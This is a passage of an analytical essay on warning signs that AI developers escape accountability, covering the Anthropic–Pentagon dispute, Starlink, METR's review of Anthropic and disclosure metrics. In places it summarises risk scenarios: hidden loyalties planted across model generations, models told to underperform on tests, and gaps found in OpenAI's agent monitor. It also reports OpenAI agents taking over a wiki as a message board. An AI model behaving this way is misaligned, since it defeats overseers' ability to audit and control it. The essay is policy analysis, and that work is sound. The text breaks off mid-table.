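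The majority then had to decide whether a supplier that openly restricts its own product is "manipulating" it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

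The two courts' facts are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic's ban on surveillance was only a promise in a contract, so the company could not enforce it through software. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and this affects the model the Pentagon receives. The refusals the government stressed in California happened when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. So the company could influence a model before delivery but not afterwards, and the D.C. Circuit majority thought this was enough to make the company a risk.

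Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. By CCIA's account, she concluded from the wording and history of the 2018 law that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees that Congress had different threats in mind.

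On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

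Until then the designation under the 2018 law stands. It stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. Lin's ruling didn't cover that designation, so Michael wasn't necessarily defying her when he said a week later that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) presented his statement as a contradiction of the judge.

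### The argument that Anthropic overstepped

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's majority making a similar point, that the president and the defence secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

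According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An officer who needed a company's permission during an attack would share a military decision with people whom voters had not authorised to make it.

The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on democratic grounds than the one on weapons. Manufacturers often say that a product isn't safe for a particular use, and Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons was mostly of this kind. But legislatures and courts should decide how closely a state may watch its citizens. If the law is out of date, as Amodei believes, Congress should change it. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and his successor might choose different limits. Even if Anthropic's terms are good, another developer could use the same power to forbid regulators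 to use its model to investigate AI companies.

In Anthropic's defence, the Pentagon had accepted both limits for about two years and was free to stop buying. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage terms. One of Anthropic's executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

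### The argument that the government retaliated

Lin and Anthropic both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The Pentagon could have escaped the two limits by ending its agreements, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Trump instead barred the company from every federal agency, including those with no part in national security, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from thousands of private customers. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to those customers. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

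The sequence of events also suggests that the designation was a punishment. Nobody at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news, and the president acted the day after Amodei publicly refused. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Officials who feared sabotage would have had little reason to pursue a deal or use the model.

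If the government did retaliate, the harm extends beyond Anthropic. A state that wants to do something questionable usually needs help from people outside government, and a supplier that refuses in public gives voters and legislators a chance to object. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

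The government can reasonably reply that Hegseth did not invent his clause to trap Anthropic, since it applied to every developer. His lawyers also said that the Pentagon would have judged the risk the same way if Amodei had refused quietly. There was a good reason for a formal exclusion too, because ending only the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would have left Claude inside products that other contractors sold to the military. However, Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this reason.

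The government was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms, but it had no good justification for ordering private companies to boycott Anthropic. Its exclusion of Anthropic from military supply chains is a less clear case, and the courts disagreed about it.

### How to measure dependence

Anthropic's limits would have been much more like public policy if the Pentagon had been unable to replace Claude. A state depends on a supplier to the extent that losing the supplier would stop it from doing essential work for longer than it can tolerate. An outsider with access to the right records could measure this in three ways:

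1. **Share of critical functions.** List the tasks that an agency cannot suspend for a week without endangering people or breaking the law, then count those that need the supplier. If 8 of 20 such tasks rely on one company's model, the share is 40 per cent. The count should include models inside other contractors' products.
2. **Time and cost of switching.** Estimate what a replacement would cost and how long it would take, then compare that time with the notice the supplier has to give.
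3. **Control over the service.** Find out whether the supplier can change or stop the service while the state is using it, or can only decline to provide the next version.

The comparison of times gives a simple measure of exposure:

exposure = time needed to replace the supplier − time before the service could end

For Halden, the hypothetical benefits supplier, the exposure was 24 − 3 = 21 months. An exposure of zero or less means the state can refuse the supplier's terms without a gap in service, although switching may still be expensive.

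On the first measure, there is no public count of the military tasks that relied on Claude. As for time, the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon set that deadline in anger, so it may be a poor guide to how long a replacement would take. Civilian agencies moved faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury removed it within about a week, which suggests that neither used it for much urgent work. Contractors had more trouble, and trade associations told Lin that some members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

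Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. But the continued interest in Mythos suggests that those vendors could not match everything Anthropic offered. An agency may be able to replace an ordinary model easily and still depend on the company with the most capable one, so an observer would need to repeat the measurements as new models come out.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is an example of much deeper dependence. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Ukraine's digital minister appealed to Musk on Twitter, and Musk switched on Starlink within hours. Ukrainian forces came to rely on it for communications and for flying drones.

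That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected the account. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the same month as the Crimea request. SpaceX disputed the report.

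Musk's refusal to provide service in Crimea affected the conduct of a war more directly than anything Anthropic did. Ukraine's government could not appeal against it or find another supplier in time. Musk had a reasonable argument, since he feared a wider war, and American sanctions complicated service there. But decisions of that kind normally belong to governments. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which at least gave an elected government a formal role in the arrangement.

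In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, though he soon added that he would never do so. This is almost exactly what Philip Pettit calls standby control. The following month, Reuters reported that Ukraine had roughly 50,000 Starlink terminals, against fewer than 1,000 for the European operator Eutelsat.

| Measure | Claude at the Pentagon | Starlink in Ukraine |
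|---|---|---|
| Share of critical functions | No public count | About 98 per cent of terminals on two networks, a rough proxy |
| Time to switch | 180 days allowed for removal | No replacement of similar size by 2025 |
| Control during use | Anthropic cannot alter or stop an installed model | SpaceX can cut coverage by area |
| Who can overrule the supplier | The supplier's own government and courts | Mainly the United States, not Ukraine |

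SpaceX has more control than Anthropic because a terminal works only while SpaceX keeps its satellites running, whereas a delivered copy of Claude runs on systems that Anthropic can't reach. An AI developer that served a government only through its own data centres would be closer to SpaceX's position. Procurement officials can therefore reduce a developer's power by insisting on installed copies that they control, even without a second supplier.

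### Refusal and compliance as signs

Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence that it was escaping accountability, because the Pentagon could replace Claude in most uses. The same refusal from a supplier with 21 months of exposure would be strong evidence, even if its reasons were good.

Compliance can be just as worrying. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to officials, which is normally appropriate in a democracy. But the public can't contest a classified use, and legislators may never have considered some lawful uses. A company that agrees to everything may also earn goodwill that protects it when regulators examine its conduct. If it agrees because it has seen what happened to Anthropic, the government has gained power over the company, and citizens have lost a possible source of warnings.

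Changes in a developer's terms are therefore more informative than whether it agrees with the government. An outsider could check whether the developer publishes its limits, applies them to all governments alike and keeps them when an official threatens unrelated parts of its business. A developer that drops a safety restriction days after such a threat, without new tests or a new law, has probably given in to pressure. A developer may also be exploiting an agency's dependence if it adds a restriction just as the agency becomes unable to switch to another supplier.

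Congress could take much of this decision away from Anthropic and the Pentagon by passing a law on how the military may use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A developer that supported such a law, and accepted its limits even where they were looser than the company's own terms, could credibly deny that it wanted a veto.

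## Frontier models that outsiders cannot inspect

Researchers who study state capture look for evidence of influence on other people. Hellman and Kaufmann asked managers about the sale of votes and decrees, and the South African inquiries examined contracts, appointments and phone records. A frontier AI developer could have a source of power that leaves no such evidence, because its strongest model may run inside the company for months before anyone else uses it.

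Suppose Halden, the hypothetical benefits supplier, had built a model that could predict which argument would make each legislator drop the audit bill. Outsiders would see a company unusually good at lobbying, but its spending, contracts and number of lobbyists would look ordinary.

U.S. Steel's reputation kept air pollution off the agenda in Gary, but a hidden capability cannot deter legislators in this way because they don't know about it. They would keep proposing bills until the company used its model against them, so an observer watching for a suspicious silence from legislators would not detect the capability.

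### How AI workers could remove a check on power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of where this could lead. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They say such systems were far beyond the models available when they published in April 2025.

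Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. AI systems that could do all of these jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. A leader could have such systems built to obey, instead of having to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar derive three risk factors from this:

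- **Loyalty to one leader.** An organisation may openly build AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. Leaders have real authority, so it is hard to specify when a system should refuse an order, and in a war or other crisis there is less time to argue about it.
- **Hidden loyalties.** A chief executive could order the AI systems inside a company to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on, until secretly loyal systems were running an army's drones.
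- **Exclusive access.** Rising costs may leave only a few developers at the frontier. Within each one, executives could demand unrestricted versions of the best model, while fewer employees would need access as AI took over the research.

These factors reinforce each other. AI systems that do research and openly obey a chief executive could insert a hidden loyalty into a model without any human except the executive knowing. Outside auditors with weaker AI might not find it. Leaders could also conceal a model's capabilities, for example by instructing it to do badly on tests.

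Long before any coup, having AI systems do most of a company's sensitive work would also leave few people in a position to refuse to cooperate or to disclose what they knew. South Africans learned of the alleged offer to Mcebisi Jonas because he described a private meeting, and OpenAI's exit agreements became public largely because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one.

A small group could also gain this kind of power without a coup. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for the extreme case: AI gives one actor or a small group great power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A developer could meet these conditions without breaking a law, for instance if governments and industries came to depend on its models and it used that dependence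 to dictate terms.

This is an extreme form of illegitimate political power. Halden's claimants lost control of one decision, and their state could regain it by rebuilding its claims department over two years.

### Rivals, chips and the state's force

The argument about coups depends on a few people getting far ahead of everyone else, which rival companies make difficult. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a government feared one developer, it could ask another for help.

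Forethought accepts that the risk would be much greater with a single leading project, but considers it serious even with several. One reason is that a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If developers improve their models twice as fast as before, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead used to.

Developers also rely on other companies for their hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. They present this as a danger, since whoever controls the hardware can limit who has powerful AI. But it also means that a developer such as Anthropic can't grow without suppliers who could refuse to serve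 it. Data centres need so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and a government could cut off their power. Reliance on suppliers restrains Google less, because it owns much of the computing capacity it uses.

The state's force is the most obvious obstacle. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both, according to Techdirt, a technology blog. The controls stopped a release that Anthropic wanted. Amazon, a supplier to Anthropic and one of its largest investors, had told the government that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

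The episode is less reassuring about unreleased models. Amazon could report the flaw because it knew about the models, and the government could act because customers were using them. The government's motives may also have been bad. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) concluded from White House officials' comments to Axios that the cause was an old grudge of Trump's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as company executives. A president who can switch off a developer's models could also demand exclusive use of them.

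AI also still has weaknesses in judgment, which a plotter would notice because seizing a state would require a great deal of it. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR updated its measure of how long a task AI can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful.

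Given these objections, a coup by an AI developer is very unlikely with the models of 2026. But rivals, suppliers and governments can restrain a developer only if they learn in time what it has built.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its unreleased work so that METR could find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A developer whose models help build their successors could quickly pull ahead of its rivals. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI developers, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

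METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 |
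| Growth of a combined benchmark score since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80 per cent, with substantial uncertainty |

METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic was therefore still some way from the company that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, where AI has replaced the researchers.

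Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and safety-minded if faster rivals would make AI more dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

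METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which they seldom do when a company publishes its own risk report. But Anthropic could still choose what METR examined, and midway through the review Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and new capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

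### Anthropic's own threshold

The assessment also showed that Anthropic knew more than it published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research by a large amount but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it gave readers less cause for concern than the private version would have.

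Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had crossed it.

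Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism may have prompted the statement. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and companies can be sued for misleading investors, so its lawyers had their own reasons for caution.

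In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access, which is evidence that the company was not trying to escape scrutiny.

Anthropic's treatment of legislators is less encouraging. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs Britain's House of Commons business committee, asked for METR's unredacted assessment. Pip White, the head of Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a reply titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that a good reason not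 to publish material does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason is a much better argument against publishing the document than against disclosing it confidentially. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks and about other countries' legislatures making the same request. It could address much of that worry by letting committee members read the document on its premises. A second refusal without such an offer would be much stronger evidence than the first that the company wants to decide who may check it. In the United States, Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the evidence.

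### Mythos and the delayed training run

In April 2026, Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Mythos was good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June the company limited Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted and offered everyone else Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. It divided access the same way for the versions it released in November.

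The security case for restricting Mythos is strong, and Anthropic restricted it openly. But the company also decided which businesses would be protected first, and a hospital or foreign government left off its list had no public body to appeal to. In an accountable arrangement, the developer would publish its criteria and a public authority could add organizations to the list.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the essay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown.

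Outsiders can learn little from the announcement about how much the delay achieved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Their *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a company has started training a model.

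Even a sincere delay leaves the decision with Anthropic, which could reverse it without asking anyone. People would still depend on the company's goodwill, which is Philip Pettit's objection to a benevolent master. Amodei seems to accept part of this objection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposes for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. If Congress enacted them, Anthropic would no longer be free to drop these restraints when they became inconvenient.

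### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI has also given outsiders access, though for a narrower purpose. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed until 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this.

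The British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

OpenAI has been slow to disclose some internal failures. In September, the public learned that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Techdirt writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months. If the allegations in California's lawsuit are right, OpenAI has delayed disclosing other failures too.

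Much less is known about Google. METR names Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon as partners in earlier trials of risk assessment. It has published studies of research speed or internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, but its home page features none on Google. Google may share more with governments in private. The UK government said in December that its institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)), but these tests can come long after a company's own staff have started using a model.

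This comparison shows that counting redactions can easily mislead. Anthropic looks bad because METR saw the company's evidence and could tell the public how much was missing. If Google withheld everything from outside researchers, there would be no redactions to count. An observer should therefore treat having no outside review as worse than having a heavily redacted one.

### Signs based on disclosure

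Developers have good reasons to keep parts of their work secret, so secrecy from the public is weak evidence. Secrecy is more worrying when a company also withholds the information from regulators, legislators and independent evaluators who could keep it confidential.

The time between internal use and disclosure is the easiest sign to measure. Brinsa points out that METR used the date on which a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which gives a simple formula:

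disclosure lag = date of public disclosure − date most staff could use the model

If staff had a model four months before the company disclosed it, and progress were twice as fast as before, the lag would hide as much improvement as eight months used to. Companies have security reasons to wait, since thieves could learn from an early announcement what to steal, and software makers need time to repair flaws the model has found. A company would satisfy both concerns by confidentially notifying a public authority on the day staff first have the model. If lags kept getting longer from one model to the next without such a notice, that would be a good reason to investigate.

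An observer can also estimate the share of evidence a company withholds from evaluators or stops them from publishing. If an evaluator relied on 20 pieces of evidence and could publish 8, the company withheld 60 per cent from the public. Evidence the evaluator requested but never saw, such as METR's dropped check on computing power, should be counted separately because outsiders cannot judge its importance. Secrecy protects research methods that rivals or foreign governments could copy. That justifies not publishing the methods, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

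It is harder to find out who may use the strongest model, particularly inside the company. The useful numbers are how many employees can use it without safeguards and how many independent organisations can use it at all. Limiting access to a small number may be prudent, because wide access to a model that can find security flaws or help design a weapon would be dangerous. The limits become worrying if access shrinks to a few executives, or if the company exempts executives from the logs that record everyone else's use. Security doesn't justify that exemption, because an unlogged executive account would be especially valuable to a spy.

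The most important sign is whether anyone outside the company can verify whose instructions a model follows. Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties by examining the model itself, its training data and the code used to train it. Companies guard all three because every extra copy is another target for thieves. Published details of an audit could also help someone evade the next one. To limit both risks, auditors could work on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions.

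METR's published work at Anthropic and OpenAI covers research speed and the monitoring of agents, not hidden loyalties. While audits for hidden loyalties remain rare, the lack of one is almost useless for comparing developers. A developer's refusal would become informative once several others had accepted such audits. Even a clean result would need careful interpretation, because auditors using weaker AI than the company's own could miss a loyalty hidden with the help of the company's best model.

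## What the cases share and which signs predict escape from accountability

An audit for hidden loyalties would test one sign at one company, but anyone watching the whole industry has to weigh many signs, nearly all of which have an innocent explanation. The nine cases, from post-communist firms to unreleased AI models, differ in how early outsiders could see the main sign and in what happened afterwards.

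| Case | Sign | Source of evidence | How early outsiders could see it | Innocent explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-communist economies | Firms pay for laws and decrees | Survey of managers | In 1999, after years of reform | Fast-growing firms had more to spend | Captor firms prospered where capture was common |
| South Africa under Zuma | Investigators lose their posts | Press, ombudswoman, leaks, testimony | Late 2014, two years before the ombudswoman's report | New managers reorganise | An inquiry found state capture |
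| Industry people in office | An adviser keeps stakes in the industry | Ethics waivers, press | Within months | Government needs expertise | Some policy wins, some defeats in Congress |
| OpenAI's internal checks | Leavers can lose equity they have earned | A former employee, leaked contracts | 2024, about five years late | Managers overlooked a clause | OpenAI dropped the threat |
| OpenAI's subpoenas | Broad demands on small critics | Recipients' accounts | Within weeks, in part | Defence against Musk's lawsuit | No ruling, and critics kept speaking |
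| AI super PACs | Heavy spending against one legislator | Campaign finance filings | Within days | Ordinary electioneering | He lost to another supporter of regulation |
| California's SB 53 | An alleged violation brings no penalty | OpenAI's own safety documents | Early for the allegation, months for the inaction | The rule was ambiguous | California sued over a later incident |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | A supplier refuses some military uses | Court records, public statements | Early 2026, when the dispute became public | The product isn't reliable enough | Two courts disagreed |
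| Unreleased models | A developer withholds evidence from legislators | An evaluator's report, published letters | Months after staff had the models | Rivals could copy the research | Unresolved |

In most of these cases, as in South Africa, outsiders noticed events early but learned what they meant much later. The clearest evidence usually came from people with special access.

Only the post-communist and South African cases include well-established capture. In the AI cases, either somebody at least partly restrained the company or the outcome is still open. All nine cases attracted attention because something already looked wrong, so they are weak evidence of how common the signs are elsewhere.

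Good data on capture often becomes available only after those responsible have lost power. Kaufmann describes a study of Tunisia in which researchers identified 220 firms owned by the family of former president Ben Ali, using the state's confiscation of the firms after the revolution. Outsiders could hardly have compiled this list while he was in power. The researchers matched the firms to tax records and found evidence that regulation had served the family's interests.

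### How far one sign should change an estimate

An observer can use the likelihood ratio to calculate how much a sign should change their mind. In this invented example, 100 of 2,000 companies (5 per cent) are escaping accountability. Of the two signs, one is common among all companies and the other is rare among accountable ones.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping companies that show it | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
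| Accountable companies that show it | 570 of 1,900 (30%) | 95 of 1,900 (5%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that a company showing it is escaping | 60 of 630, about 10% | 50 of 145, about 34% |

The rare sign is much stronger evidence, even though fewer of the escaping companies show it, because so few accountable companies do. But about two-thirds of the companies that show it are still accountable, so a single strong sign justifies an investigation but not a penalty.

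The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate, which nobody knows for AI developers. If only 1 per cent of companies were escaping accountability, the rare sign would raise the estimate to about 9 per cent instead of 34 per cent. People who agree on how strong a sign is as evidence can therefore reach different conclusions about a company because they started from different estimates.

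The absence of a sign is also evidence, though often weak. Half of the escaping companies in the example don't show the rare sign, so not finding it lowers the estimate only from 5 per cent to a little under 3.

### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios can be misleading when a company shows several signs. Suppose a developer lobbies heavily, donates to campaigns and hires former officials, and each sign has a ratio of 2. Multiplying gives 8, which would raise the estimate from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent.

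That is correct only if the signs are independent of each other both among companies that are escaping accountability and among those that are not. But all three may follow from one decision to open a large policy office. If every company with such an office shows all three signs, and no other company shows any, the second and third signs add no information and the estimate should stay at about 10 per cent.

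Most real signs overlap partly. The correct rule is:

combined ratio = ratio for the first sign × ratio for the second sign among companies that already show the first

If 90 per cent of donating companies that escape accountability also hire former officials, and 85 per cent of donating companies that are held accountable do too, the second ratio is 90 ÷ 85, or about 1.06. An observer who already knew about the donations would barely change their estimate after learning about the hiring.

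OpenAI's subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits came from a single lawsuit, so an observer should not count them as seven signs. The same applies to news reports, because ten articles may all rely on one leaked document.

### A ranking of the signs

No AI company's final outcome is known, so nobody can measure which signs come before an escape from accountability, and any ranking of them is a judgement. This ranking is based on how rare each sign seems to be among companies that still answer to courts and voters, and on how well the innocent explanations for it held up in the nine cases.

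Lobbying, political donations and hiring former officials are common and weak signs, and a likelihood ratio above 1.5 for any of them would be surprising. The way a payment is made can be more informative than its size, as with the super PAC payments made through new Delaware companies.

Litigation and refusing the state are ambiguous signs, because their meaning depends on details that a count omits, such as how broad a subpoena is or how long a government needs to replace its supplier. Stead and Hobbs call the Anthropic dispute a "warning shot" about concentrated power, but the court records support worries about the Pentagon's power as well as the company's.

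The rarer and stronger signs are unpunished violations, disabled overseers and hidden capability. As a guess, a clear violation that officials knew about and left unpunished might have a ratio between 5 and 10. It is stronger evidence than lobbying because it shows that a check failed, not just that a company tried to influence one. No 2026 case yet fits that description, because the rule OpenAI allegedly broke was arguably unclear.

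An overseer is disabled when they lose their post, powers or budget after examining a company or its allies. In South Africa this happened before the attempt to take over the Treasury, which makes it the best-supported early sign in the nine cases. But it counts as a sign only if the loss is connected to the company, and nobody has shown such a connection for the dismissal of the head of the Copyright Office.

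Hidden capability belongs with the stronger signs mainly because of what it would make possible, since no case has confirmed that it predicts escape from accountability. Its visible sign is a developer's refusal to give confidential access, but a developer can also refuse because its lawyers are cautious.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to track power in the AI industry, by measuring the power that companies, governments, universities and civil society have over one another. Its framework builds on Robert Dahl's definition of power as a relationship between two actors, so it describes each pair separately, using six dimensions. Halden, the hypothetical benefits supplier, illustrates how these dimensions would work.

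| Dimension | Meaning | Halden's power over the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | The resources that A can use | The system that decides benefit claims |
| Means | How A uses them on B | A warning that it would end the contract |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | Support for the audit bill |
| Degree | How far A changes the chance of an action | From 60 to 10 per cent, say |
| Cost to A | What influencing B costs A | A telephone call, and the contract if Halden has to carry out the warning |
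| Cost to B | What complying or refusing costs B | No audits, or two years of disrupted payments |

The framework is much better than counting money or lobbyists, which covers only some of the bases and means of power. But estimating the degree of power still requires guessing what the governor would have done without the call, which is a familiar problem with Dahl's definition.

The index has no scores yet because Kim and colleagues completed only the first, conceptual step of a ten-step process for building an index. They recommend choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until their views stop changing. The experts would come from industry, government, universities and civil society. Anonymity matters more than usual here because a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a famous researcher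 or an executive in open discussion.

For early warning about one company, the framework has three limitations:

- It treats the technology sector as one group in its initial form, although a final version could score companies separately.
- It measures power without asking whether anyone authorised it. The researchers rightly say that some inequality is desirable, since governments should have more power than companies to make rules.
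- It concentrates on power that somebody exercises and leaves aside capacities that nobody has used. It could therefore miss standby control, such as Halden's in the year when nobody drafted a bill.

### Why one score can mislead

The ten steps come from the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's research centre to help people combine many measures into one number. According to the handbook, weights are essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. Weighting every measure equally is also a choice, and it favours whichever topic has the most measures.

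In this invented example, two developers receive scores from 0 (no concern) to 10 (great concern).

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 9 | 3 |
| Donations | 9 | 3 |
| Hiring former officials | 9 | 3 |
| Disabled overseers | 1 | 9 |
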